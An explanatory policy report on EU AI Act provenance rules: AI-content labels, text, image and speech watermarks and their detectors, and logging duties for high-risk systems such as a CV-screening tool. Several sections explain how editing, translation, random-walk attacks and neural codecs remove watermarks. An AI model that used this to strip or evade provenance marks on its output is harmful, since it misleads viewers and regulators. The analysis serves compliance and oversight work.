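The wording of a label affects what people think it means. In *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?*, Epstein and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which content various labels should apply to. People mostly applied "AI generated" to content that AI had made, whether or not it was misleading, and tended to apply "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. The Code's "AI" icon is the first kind of label. It suits Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose that content is artificial, but viewers can't learn from it whether to believe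 a picture.

People draw conclusions about whether a text is true from labels about its origin. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision. A label could therefore make some readers trust the press officer's draft less, without good reason, when Claude had only tidied it.

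Labelling only some AI content may mislead people about the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made other false headlines, which had no warning, seem more accurate. The study tested fact-checking warnings, and AI labels may work differently. But if the effect carries over, a platform that labels a third of its AI pictures makes the other two-thirds a little more convincing, which a hidden mark that nobody reads would not do.

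AI-generated content may influence even people who notice and believe its label. In experiments by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Explicit warnings helped, but the video still influenced many participants' judgement of the person's guilt, including some who accepted that it was fake.

Most of these experiments showed the label prominently to participants who were paid to be attentive, so they are better evidence of how people interpret labels than of whether people notice a small icon while scrolling. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories "may" run panel studies on whether people understand detection results. The Code would be more useful if it required these studies and if they included people who hadn't been told to look for a label.

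### Rules that also bind platforms: China and California

China and California both give platforms a legal role in passing the information on, though they do it differently.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require generators to put an implicit label in a file's metadata, and also an explicit label that people can see or hear on content likely to confuse the public. Users who post AI content must declare it. The platform then has to check the metadata and choose among three public notices:

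- If the metadata records AI generation, the platform labels the content as AI-generated.
- If it doesn't, but the uploader declares the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

The graded wording is sensible because viewers can see how good the evidence is. The scheme also covers the fan, who would have to declare the picture, and the stranger, who would see a notice without opening anything. Its weak point is the metadata, which a screenshot removes. After that, the notice depends on an honest uploader or on the platform's guess, and the platform will put a "suspected" notice on some real photographs. A user can also ask a generator's provider for a copy without the visible label, and the provider may agree if it makes the user's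 responsibilities clear and keeps records for at least six months.

California's 2024 AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free public detector. They face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In 2025 the legislature postponed these duties to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply, and added duties for platforms.

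Those platform duties start on 1 January 2027 for large social networks, file-sharing and mass messaging services, and search engines. These platforms must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it shows that content is AI-generated, and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, camera and phone makers must also offer an option to record provenance data in what their devices capture, which should help people confirm that a photograph is real as well as identify artificial ones.

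The table compares the three sets of rules on the fan's picture.

| Question | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the generator embed a hidden mark? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has over a million monthly users |
| Must the fan declare or label the picture? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the platform look for the mark? | Not under the AI Act | Yes, in metadata | Yes, from 2027, if it follows a common standard |
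| Must the platform inform viewers? | Not under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |

California's approach looks like the easier one for the EU to borrow. It doesn't require private individuals to disclose that their jokes are AI-generated, and it has platforms pass on information they already receive instead of guessing whether content is AI-generated. It would have covered the failure in the Washington Post's test, where the credentials were in the file but seven platforms didn't tell viewers. But it probably won't help much with proprietary watermarks, because a platform can't read them without the provider's detector, and they may be the only marks left in a file that has lost its metadata. A European version would work better after February 2027, if the Code's signatories have by then given platforms a common way to query their detectors.

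Some of this could reach Europe without a new law, since a platform that builds a label for California can also switch it on in Lisbon. But it may choose not to, just as OpenAI limited ChatGPT's text watermark to the EU. Encouragement in the Guidelines doesn't remove that choice. An authority enforcing Article 50 can act against a generator that fails to mark the fan's picture or offers no usable detector, but it can't fine the social network for deleting the mark.

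## What effective, reliable, robust and interoperable mean in numbers

An authority can easily judge a provider that never marks its pictures, or that marks them but offers no detector. A provider whose detector works some of the time is harder to judge, because Article 50(2) names four qualities but sets no minimum detection rate.

### Four criteria without a pass mark

Two numbers describe most of what a detector does: the true-positive rate, which is the share of marked items it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked items it flags. The European Commission defines the four criteria in point 79 of the Guidelines without using either number. The Code has a matching measure for each criterion.

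| Criterion | Definition in the Guidelines | What the Code requires of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution can detect the provider's marks and enable people to distinguish its AI content | Measure 3.1: people can access the detection results and understand them |
| Reliable | It accurately tells the provider's AI content from other content in normal conditions, across the variety of content the system makes | Measure 3.2: low error rates on unaltered content of varied length, size and meaning |
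| Robust | It still does so in varying conditions, after both common alterations and deliberate attacks | Measure 3.3: the same metrics, after typical processing and plausible attacks |
| Interoperable | Different firms' solutions work together, whichever marking technique each firm uses | Measure 3.4: standard metadata now, and connected watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

The European Commission's Code has "no quantitative evaluation metric" for effectiveness and relies on an assessment with users instead. That is reasonable, because a detector can be right every time and still give results that nobody understands. For reliability and robustness, signatories must measure error rates and show that they are low, but the Code doesn't define "low", so one firm could use the word for 1% and another for 20%.

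The Code's glossary makes this worse by relating "error rate" to the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, this counts only false alarms, so a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of zero. Measure 3.2 separately requires signatories to show how accurately the detector finds their marks, so a firm shouldn't be able to rely on the literal reading in an inspection. But it could still quote only the false-alarm rate in a summary.

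Signatories are also assessed on all their marks together. Signed metadata can partly make up for a weak watermark in a picture, but free-form text has only its watermark, which has to meet the criteria alone.

The four words can have other meanings. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025), written before the Guidelines, took "effective" to mean that a watermark is easy to implement and doesn't reduce the quality of the model's output. The Commission's definition doesn't mention output quality, so a watermark that made a chatbot's prose worse could still be legally effective. The paper concluded that no text watermarking method yet met all the Act's criteria. It left interoperability out of the comparison because there was too little evidence to score it.

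### How feasibility sets the standard

Because there is no pass mark, compliance depends mostly on the feasibility clause. The European Commission treats a solution as technically feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology, methods and engineering practices, within the system's own architecture and operating environment. To apply this definition, or to judge what counts as accepted good practice, an authority needs to know how well current techniques perform.

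Suppose a provider's detector finds 60% of its marked pictures after ordinary compression, while a product on the market finds 95%. The provider then needs a good reason for not using that product, such as disproportionate cost. If nothing on the market does better than 60%, that rate may be lawful, but it can become unlawful as the state of the art develops.

The clause matters most for text. Measure 3.3 lists paraphrasing and translation cycles among the "typical processing operations" that marks should withstand, alongside cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Yet translation can defeat the text watermarks of two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies can justify this only by arguing that no feasible method would do better.

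That argument is hard to check while signatories test against their own benchmarks. A provider that tests its watermark mainly on 2,000-token essays will get a much better result than one that tests it on 200-token replies. To prevent this, the Code requires a variety of lengths and subjects, but it doesn't fix the proportions. According to Nemecek and colleagues, even published benchmarks for text watermarks differ in their text lengths, their attacks and the false-positive rates at which they report detection.

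### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

SynthID-Text is the best-documented text watermark in commercial use. Google applies it in Gemini, and Anthropic's watermark builds on the same approach. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text chooses each word through a small knockout tournament.

Suppose the model has written "The sky over Lisbon was" and could continue with "grey", "overcast" or "cloudy". A tournament with three rounds works as follows:

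1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key and computes a number from them, the seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Without the key, these scores look like coin flips.
3. It draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities. It might draw "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "cloudy" once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score wins, and chance decides ties.
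5. The four winners meet in new pairs under the second-round scores, and the last two under the third-round scores. The final winner becomes the next word.

The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recomputes the scores of every token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, while marked text averages higher because tokens that scored 1 tended to win. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because every round reduces the randomness left in the model's choice of token.

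That freedom determines how strong the watermark can be. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the formula for a single round. If *C* is the probability that two draws from the model produce the same token, the winner scores 1 with probability

1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4.

If the model gives two words a 50% probability each, *C* is 0.5 and the winner scores 1 in 62.5% of cases. If it gives one word a 99% probability, *C* is about 0.98 and the figure drops to 50.5%, barely above chance. A detector would need a very large number of such words to find a signal.

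This could become a bigger problem as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. If a provider upgrades its model without changing the watermark's settings, the watermark could therefore become harder to detect, so test results from the old model aren't good evidence about the new one.

A tournament with two candidates in each match doesn't change how often the model picks each word, averaged over all possible seeds. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers among about 20 million Gemini responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within chance. Putting more candidates in each match can make the mark easier to detect, but it changes how often the model picks each word.

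### An outside test of the method

Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: with the watermark, without it from the same random starting point, and without it from a different one. The researchers used the difference between the two unwatermarked answers as a baseline for the watermark's effect.

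At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages, the detector found 39% of the marked passages from each model at 200 tokens. At 400 tokens, it found 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama.

This detector missed 61 of every 100 unedited watermarked passages at about the length where the Code starts to require a watermark on free-form text. A provider with the same results would have marked every text as the Code requires, but the detector would still have missed the watermark in most of its shorter texts.

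The same models also wrote solutions to 364 programming problems. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.78 and 0.82 for full-length prose, but only 0.55 and 0.57 for code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

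The paper treats code as subject to the marking duty, but the Guidelines exclude source code, so this result matters less in law than the paper suggests. But the cause, a lack of choice between words, also affects short factual answers, many of which the duty still covers.

The watermark did little harm to quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts a text, changed by 0.3% on both models. On Llama, changing the random starting point alone moved it by 1.5%. An AI judge that compared unlabelled marked and unmarked answers showed almost no preference. In the programming tests, 61.8% of Gemma's solutions worked with the watermark and 61.4% without it. For Llama, the watermark lowered the share from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but real loss.

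These results come from tests of the published method on two fairly small models, not on any deployed product. Google or Anthropic may use stronger settings or a better detector. The researchers scored texts by a plain average, although the open-source release also includes a trained detector. However, a more capable model may have fewer likely choices for each word, which would weaken the watermark. The true rate for Claude or Gemini could therefore be higher or lower than 39%. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no provider that had published how it calibrated its detector.

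### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the texts carry a mark, as well as on the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99 out of 100 flags are correct. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 readers' letters, each about 200 tokens long, using a detector with the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured.

| | 1% of letters marked | 10% of letters marked |
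|---|---|---|
| Marked letters | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 39 | 390 |
| False flags | 99 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 81% |
| Marked letters missed | 61 | 610 |

If only 1% of the letters carry the mark, nearly three-quarters of the readers the detector flags never used the model, even though the detector is equally good in both columns. The newspaper can raise the share of correct flags by checking only letters that already look suspicious, because more of those are likely to be marked. This is one reason to give text detectors to fact-checkers before giving them to teachers who would scan every essay.

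The example also shows why a single error rate is a poor measure of reliability. In the first column, the detector makes 160 mistakes (99 false flags and 61 misses), so it is wrong about 1.6% of the letters. A broken detector that never flags anything makes only 100 mistakes, or 1.0%, so an authority that compared only the overall rates would prefer it.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but causes more misses. Google's released detector avoids some of both by returning "uncertain" when the evidence is weak. This is more honest towards the person checking a text, but it gives providers another way to make a detector look better. A provider could publish a very low error rate that excludes uncertain results, even if its detector returned "uncertain" for most short texts, so the error rate means little without the share of uncertain results.

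### What editing does to a text watermark

So far nobody has touched the text. Delbianco and colleagues work out what happens when somebody replaces some of the words. In a watermark like SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on the token itself and on the *h* tokens before it. If an editor replaces any one of these *h* + 1 tokens, the score becomes a coin flip again. When the editor replaces each token with probability *δ*, the share of the signal that survives is

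*ρ* = (1 − *δ*)^(*h* + 1).

SynthID-Text uses *h* = 4, so replacing one token in ten leaves 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the signal.

The loss increases the length of text that a detector needs. Let *ε* be the amount by which an unedited marked text's average score exceeds 0.5, so that *ερ* remains after editing. The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√*n*). If the detector needs a gap of *k* standard deviations to reach its target error rates, then

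*ερ* = *k*/(2√*n*), and so *n* = *k*²/(4*ε*²*ρ*²).

The required length therefore grows with the inverse square of the surviving signal. For *ρ* = 0.59, it is 2.9 times as long, so a detector that needed 400 tokens before the edit needs about 1,150 afterwards. If one token in five is replaced, the detector needs more than nine times the original length.

The square appears because the detector cannot separate the scores the editor has ruined from the intact ones, so the ruined scores stay in the average and pull it towards 0.5. A provider that overlooked this would overstate its watermark's robustness. For a text of about 4,000 tokens, the mistaken calculation predicts that a watermark can tolerate the replacement of 36% of the tokens, but the limit in the researchers' simulation was 20%.

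The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The editor replaces each token independently of the others.
- The editor doesn't know the key.
- The text keeps its length and its division into tokens.
- Each score that an edit touches becomes as random as a score in unmarked text.

Real editing often breaks the first assumption. Rewriting only one paragraph damages fewer groups of five tokens than changing the same number of words throughout the text, so the formula overstates the damage in that case. It doesn't cover insertions, paraphrases or translations.

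A provider could make the watermark more robust to edits by using a shorter window. With *h* = 1, a 10% edit leaves 81% of the signal, and the required length grows by only half. But as Souverain explains, short windows make it easier for an attacker to learn the pattern and forge the mark on text the model did not generate. Measure 3.3 covers both removal and forgery, so a provider has to trade protection against one for protection against the other, and a single robustness score would not show that choice.

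Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a one-round tournament with a detector that could return "inconclusive". With 10% of tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens, where about two-thirds were inconclusive, and in 90% at 3,200 tokens. The simulation used artificial word probabilities instead of a real language model, so the increase with text length is more informative than the exact percentages.

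They also measured how often the detector wrongly answers "no watermark". When they calibrated it on unedited text and then tested it on marked texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, it gave this wrong answer for 80% to 99.8% of them. The rate was about 10% when they calibrated it on text with the same amount of editing. A provider that tests only unedited output could therefore report excellent reliability and still give the wrong answer about most texts that people have edited before sharing.

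### Two impossibility theorems

A provider could not justify a weak detector by citing the two theorems that seem to prove detection impossible, because both prove less than that.

The first comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), which defines a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools. One checks whether an answer is as good as the original. The other makes small random changes that often preserve quality and can, over many steps, lead to a wide range of other good answers.

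The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. The text gradually drifts towards a random choice among all good answers. Most of these must be unmarked, because otherwise the detector would often flag good human writing. The attacker doesn't need the key or even the name of the watermarking method. The final text doesn't have to keep the original's meaning either; for example, a student who wants a good grade can use any essay that would earn it.

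The theorem therefore rules out a mark that nobody can ever remove, and an authority can't reasonably read "robust" as requiring one. It doesn't prove that marks disappear under compression or light editing, or that most people would try to remove them, so a provider can't use it to justify a mark that vanishes when somebody corrects a few words. Zhang and colleagues list uses for weaker watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making misinformation more expensive to produce.

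The second theorem concerns detection in general. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, measure how far apart human and machine text are by their total variation distance, *TV*. It is 0 if the two kinds of text follow exactly the same probabilities and 1 if they never overlap. For every possible detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *TV* − *TV*²/2.

If *TV* is 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. The formula is a theorem, but the forecast that detection will get harder also assumes that better models write more like people and so reduce *TV*. Sadasivan and colleagues offer some evidence for this assumption, and they acknowledge that the true *TV* is extremely hard to estimate.

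This is a problem for "AI checkers" that guess from style. The Code already treats such methods as too immature to satisfy Article 50(2) and makes them optional. A watermark, however, deliberately makes machine text differ from human text, so the bound for watermarked text can be close to 1, according to the paper.

A reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), shows that even a small difference between human and AI text is enough for detection if the detector has enough samples. As long as the two kinds of text differ at all, the distance between collections of them approaches 1 as the collections grow. That could help a platform judge an account that has posted 500 reviews, but it won't help a shopper who is reading a single review.

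### Images and sound

Watermarks are detected much more reliably in images than in text, at least in the developer's own test. *SynthID-Image* (2025) compares a version of Google's image watermark with seven other methods on 10,000 photographs, using 30 common alterations such as colour changes, added noise and cropping. The target false-positive rate was 0.1%, ten times stricter than in the text experiment. Google's watermark had a true-positive rate of 99.98% across all the alterations, while the others ranged from about 66% to 91%. With each alteration at its most severe, Google's rate was 99.7% and the next best was 83%.

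If 1% of 10,000 pictures carried the mark, those rates would give about 100 correct flags and 10 false ones. That means 91% of flags would be right, compared with 28% for the letters, so a provider can hardly use the difficulty of detecting marks in text to defend a poor image detector.

Google chose the alterations and ran the competing methods itself, and the main comparison doesn't include an attacker trying to remove the mark. It is also unclear whether the result sets the legal standard for other firms, because that depends on whether they can buy the technology. If Google licenses this watermark widely, a provider whose own mark survives 70% of ordinary alterations will find it hard to explain why it didn't buy a better one, but it can easily explain this if only a few partners have access.

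Speech watermarks are very robust to some alterations and not at all robust to others. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested them on 1,000 recordings at a false-positive rate of 1%. Some of the alterations used neural codecs, which compress speech into a very compact code with a neural network and then regenerate the sound from it. The table compares AudioSeal, an existing watermark, with a new one that Juvela trained to survive two of these codecs, Mimi and SNAC.

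| Alteration | AudioSeal: marks found | New watermark: marks found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3 at 32 kbit/s | 100% | 87.2% |
| Reverberation | 81.7% | 25.4% |
| Mimi | 1.3% | 83.6% |
| SNAC | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| NanoCodec (not used in training) | 0.9% | 77.2% |

AudioSeal survives MP3 compression perfectly, but after the neural codecs its detector flags marked recordings about as often as unmarked ones. A provider that tested only MP3 and similar formats could truthfully report a perfect score. The new watermark does far better against neural codecs but much worse with reverberation, which a recording picks up when somebody plays it aloud in a room. The Code lists playback and re-recording among the ordinary alterations that a mark should survive, so neither watermark is clearly more robust.

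It isn't obvious whether a neural codec counts as an attack or as ordinary processing. Today somebody might use one deliberately to strip a watermark. If messaging apps adopted neural codecs to save bandwidth, people would strip watermarks just by sending voice messages, and providers would have to prepare for that.

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) shows why a true-positive rate isn't enough to judge a detector. After the researchers added white noise, their watermark, DeltaMark, had a true-positive rate of 99.7%, compared with 52% for AudioSeal. But DeltaMark's detector also flagged 15.1% of unmarked recordings, while AudioSeal's flagged none. Among 10,000 noisy recordings of which 100 were marked, DeltaMark would produce about 100 correct flags and 1,500 false ones. AudioSeal would find only about half the marked recordings, but all its flags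 would be correct.

### Connecting the detectors by 2 February 2027

Article 50(2) has required interoperable solutions since it began to apply, but the Code phases in the requirement. Signatories must use established standards for signed metadata from the start. For watermarks, they must first publish how others can use their detectors. By 2 February 2027, they must connect those detectors through a standard query method, public signposts, a shared detector or something comparable.

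If one firm uses signposts and another joins a shared detector, both meet the deadline, but someone with a picture of unknown origin may still have to try two tools. The European Commission's Code partly guards against this by requiring a shared detector to be able to work with other detection solutions. Google's SynthID Detector, which already covers some partners' marks, looks like an early shared detector, though it would also have to be open to any signatory that wanted to join, including small firms.

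Signposts suit pictures better than free-form text, because text has no metadata to hold them and the published version of SynthID-Text carries no message that could name a provider. The standard query method looks more practical for text, but it would connect detectors that most people aren't allowed to use.

It could also increase false flags. Suppose a checking program sends one unmarked letter to 20 text detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags the letter is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, even though every provider could truthfully report a 1% rate. Delbianco and colleagues warn that error guarantees break down in this way when someone consults many detectors and acts on any positive result. To prevent this, the program would have to require stronger evidence from each detector, which would make it miss more marked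 texts.

Detectors that run on people's own devices, as the European Commission would prefer, protect privacy but can make watermarks easier to remove. *SynthID-Image* warns that an attacker who has a copy of the detection model can remove the watermark particularly easily. An online service can at least limit how often an attacker tests a picture. Under the Code, signatories are to connect their detectors without making other watermarks less robust, but the Code does not specify how.

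## What counts as a record of an AI system's behaviour

Even a perfect detector can only establish that an AI system produced something. To find out why a system that screens job applications gave one applicant 41 points and another 75, somebody needs a record of what the system did. The AI Act requires such records only for high-risk systems.

### Logs, documentation and evidence

A log consists of entries that a system writes automatically while it runs. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft international standard on AI logging, each entry records something specific, such as an input, an output, an error or a decision.

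Technical documentation is the provider's own description of the system. Under Recital 71 of the Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), this documentation should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and how the provider trained and tested it. For a CV-screening system, the documentation might describe a test for bias before the product went on sale, while the log would show that the system scored a particular CV at 10:32 on a Tuesday.

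Whether a record counts as evidence depends on what somebody wants to find out. A timestamp is good evidence that a system was running on a given day, but it isn't evidence that the system treated an applicant fairly. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log of an AI agent's activity may satisfy part of the duty to record and still fail to support human oversight, because an overseer can't tell from the entries what they mean or how they relate to the decision in dispute. According to the paper, a well-structured record can help to show that oversight took place, but keeping one doesn't discharge the duty to oversee.

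### What the Act requires firms to keep

Article 12(1) requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* stresses that "automatic" means the system has to generate the log itself, so a recruiter's handwritten notes don't count.

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. If a CV-screening tool runs on its provider's servers, the employer may control no logs and have to ask the provider for them before it can answer a rejected applicant.

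Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's design, data, test reports, oversight measures and plan for monitoring after sale. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority investigating an old complaint may therefore find detailed documentation of how the system was supposed to work but no record of what it did in use.

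Read literally, Article 12(1) also requires only that the system be able to keep logs. It doesn't require anyone to leave logging switched on, and Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs that exist. The gap matters less because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and a provider can add a sentence there requiring them to keep logging on.

#### Purposes instead of contents

The current text of Article 12(2), as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces it, doesn't list what a log must contain. It requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" and says what the recorded events must be relevant for:

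- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the product after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The list doesn't include helping an affected person contest a decision. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but doesn't specify what records the deployer must keep to give one.

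Only remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, have an itemised list of what their logs must contain at a minimum. Under Article 12(3), the logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An inspector can check these items in minutes, but the list omits the software version and the closeness of the match. It also omits inputs that produced no match, which protects the privacy of passers-by but means that there may be no record of a suspect whom the system missed.

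For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out what to record from the purposes of the record. The aai-institute guide to record-keeping notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

### The draft standards

Two unfinished standards are meant to fill this gap. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging that European bodies are adopting, and prEN 18229-1 comes from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one fits that content into the AI Act and provides the mapping to the Act's requirements that creates a presumption of conformity.

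| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft open to comments from national standards bodies since 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |

DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, still lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. The Commission would then have to cite it in the Official Journal before it could carry a presumption of conformity. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that EN 18286, on quality management, became the first AI Act standard to be cited there, in October 2026.

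The public has seen little of this work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN sells the draft standard on human oversight from €105.20 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), a high price for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what an employer should have recorded.

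#### What the drafts would have firms record

The version of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025 makes risk the provider's main criterion for deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which relevant ones to log. Triggers for a log entry can come from ordinary operation (a software error, an unusual input or a user's request and its outcome), automated monitoring (signs of bias or of drift in the model) and human intervention.

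According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, most of the information that logs must capture concerns errors: error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. Logs must also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These records help an engineer diagnose a crashed server, but they are less useful to a rejected applicant, because a system that wrongly marks her down has usually run without any error the software could detect.

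The draft is more useful where it requires providers to explain their logging choices. In the technical documentation, they have to justify their criteria for logging an event and any limits due to privacy, memory or processing power. They also have to specify what happens if the log runs out of space. An authority can then at least see why a field is missing and dispute the reason. The weakness is that a firm that complies only symbolically can still write a very good justification.

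CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, comes closer to the Act's purpose. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This test concerns the system as a whole, and a system that meets both conditions can still misread an individual CV.

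The draft also links the retention period to harm. If a harm is irreversible, the logs must last until somebody can identify it and trace its source, which may take much longer than six months. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur. A recruiter's failure to carry out a required review could therefore be an event worth logging, although most software records only what happens.

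### Two logs of one rejection

Suppose a logistics firm in Porto advertises for transport planners in March 2028 and receives 1,200 applications. It uses a CV-screening tool, which the Act treats as high-risk because recruitment is one of the listed areas. An applicant with ten years of experience scores 41, below the cut-off of 60, and the firm rejects her. She complains to the authority.

The table shows that the tool's file reader skipped the right-hand column of her two-column CV, a fact that neither she nor the authority knows yet.

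| Field | Thin log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:32:07 | 14 March, 10:32:07 |
| Model version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Score | 41 | 41 |
| Input | – | Digest of the CV file and a pointer to the stored copy |
| Configuration | – | Cut-off 60; minus 25 points for a career gap of over a year |
| Tools called | – | File reader 1.8, which extracted three jobs |
| Human action | – | Recruiter 17 could override; confirmed the rejection; reason "below cut-off" |

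#### Reconstructing the decision

With the thin log, the authority knows only that version 3.2 gave somebody 41 points. It can ask the firm to run the applicant's CV again, but if the firm has changed the settings since March, a different score may only reflect the new settings.

With the fuller log, the authority can check that the stored CV matches the digest, restore the old settings and repeat the run. It would soon notice that the CV lists five jobs but the file reader found only three. If it adds the missing jobs by hand and the score rises to 66, it has traced the problem to the file reader rather than the model. If the tool uses a language model that picks words at random, the score may vary between runs, so the authority would have to repeat the run perhaps 50 times to see whether 41 is typical.

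The rerun also depends on the label "3.2". If the tool sends CVs to another company's language model, that company may update the model without changing its name. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a method for investigating AI incidents, says the Act points towards a need for "model version attestation", or proof of which model ran, but doesn't yet define it.

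#### Finding similar cases

An authority that finds one misread CV will want to find the rest. In the fuller log, it can search for every application that lost points for a career gap after file reader 1.8 processed it, then compare those with the stored CVs. The thin log only lets it list everyone who scored below 60, which could be 900 people.

Neither log would settle a complaint about discrimination. If the applicant suspects that the tool penalises women who took parental leave, the authority needs to know which applicants were women. Neither log records that, so the authority would have to work from the CVs or ask the applicants.

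#### Noticing missing entries

Suppose the log contains 1,163 entries. The authority can't tell from either version that any are missing. It discovers the shortfall only because the firm's recruitment inbox, a separate system, counted 1,200 applications. Only the fuller version then lets the authority identify the 37 missing applicants, by matching the log's input references with the inbox. If somebody had deleted entries, gaps in the serial numbers would show it, but serial numbers wouldn't help if the logging software had crashed before it assigned numbers to those applications.

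The human entries can also reveal things nobody meant to record. If recruiter 17 confirmed 300 rejections in nine minutes, each with the reason "below cut-off", the recruiter spent less than two seconds on each on average. The record has every required field and the stated reasons are true, but the timestamps show that there was hardly any oversight.

#### Is the thin log lawful?

A log of times and scores probably doesn't satisfy Article 12 for a hiring tool, although the authority would have to argue the point. The logged events must be relevant for identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights, and an authority can't identify a pattern of unfair rejections from times and scores. The provider would reply that Article 12 makes the level of traceability depend on the system's purpose, that it recorded the version as the draft standard's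 definition implies, and that nobody told it to record more.

Some official guidance weakens the provider's position. A guide to records from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) lists the model version and configuration, the input data and their source, and the outputs among a record's common contents. In one of its examples, a system for promoting employees that is very close to the Porto case, the log covers each candidate's profile, the scores and assessors' comments, who did what, and the justification for the final decision. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA presents its examples as illustrations. Still, a provider that had read it couldn't easily claim that a three-field log was normal practice.

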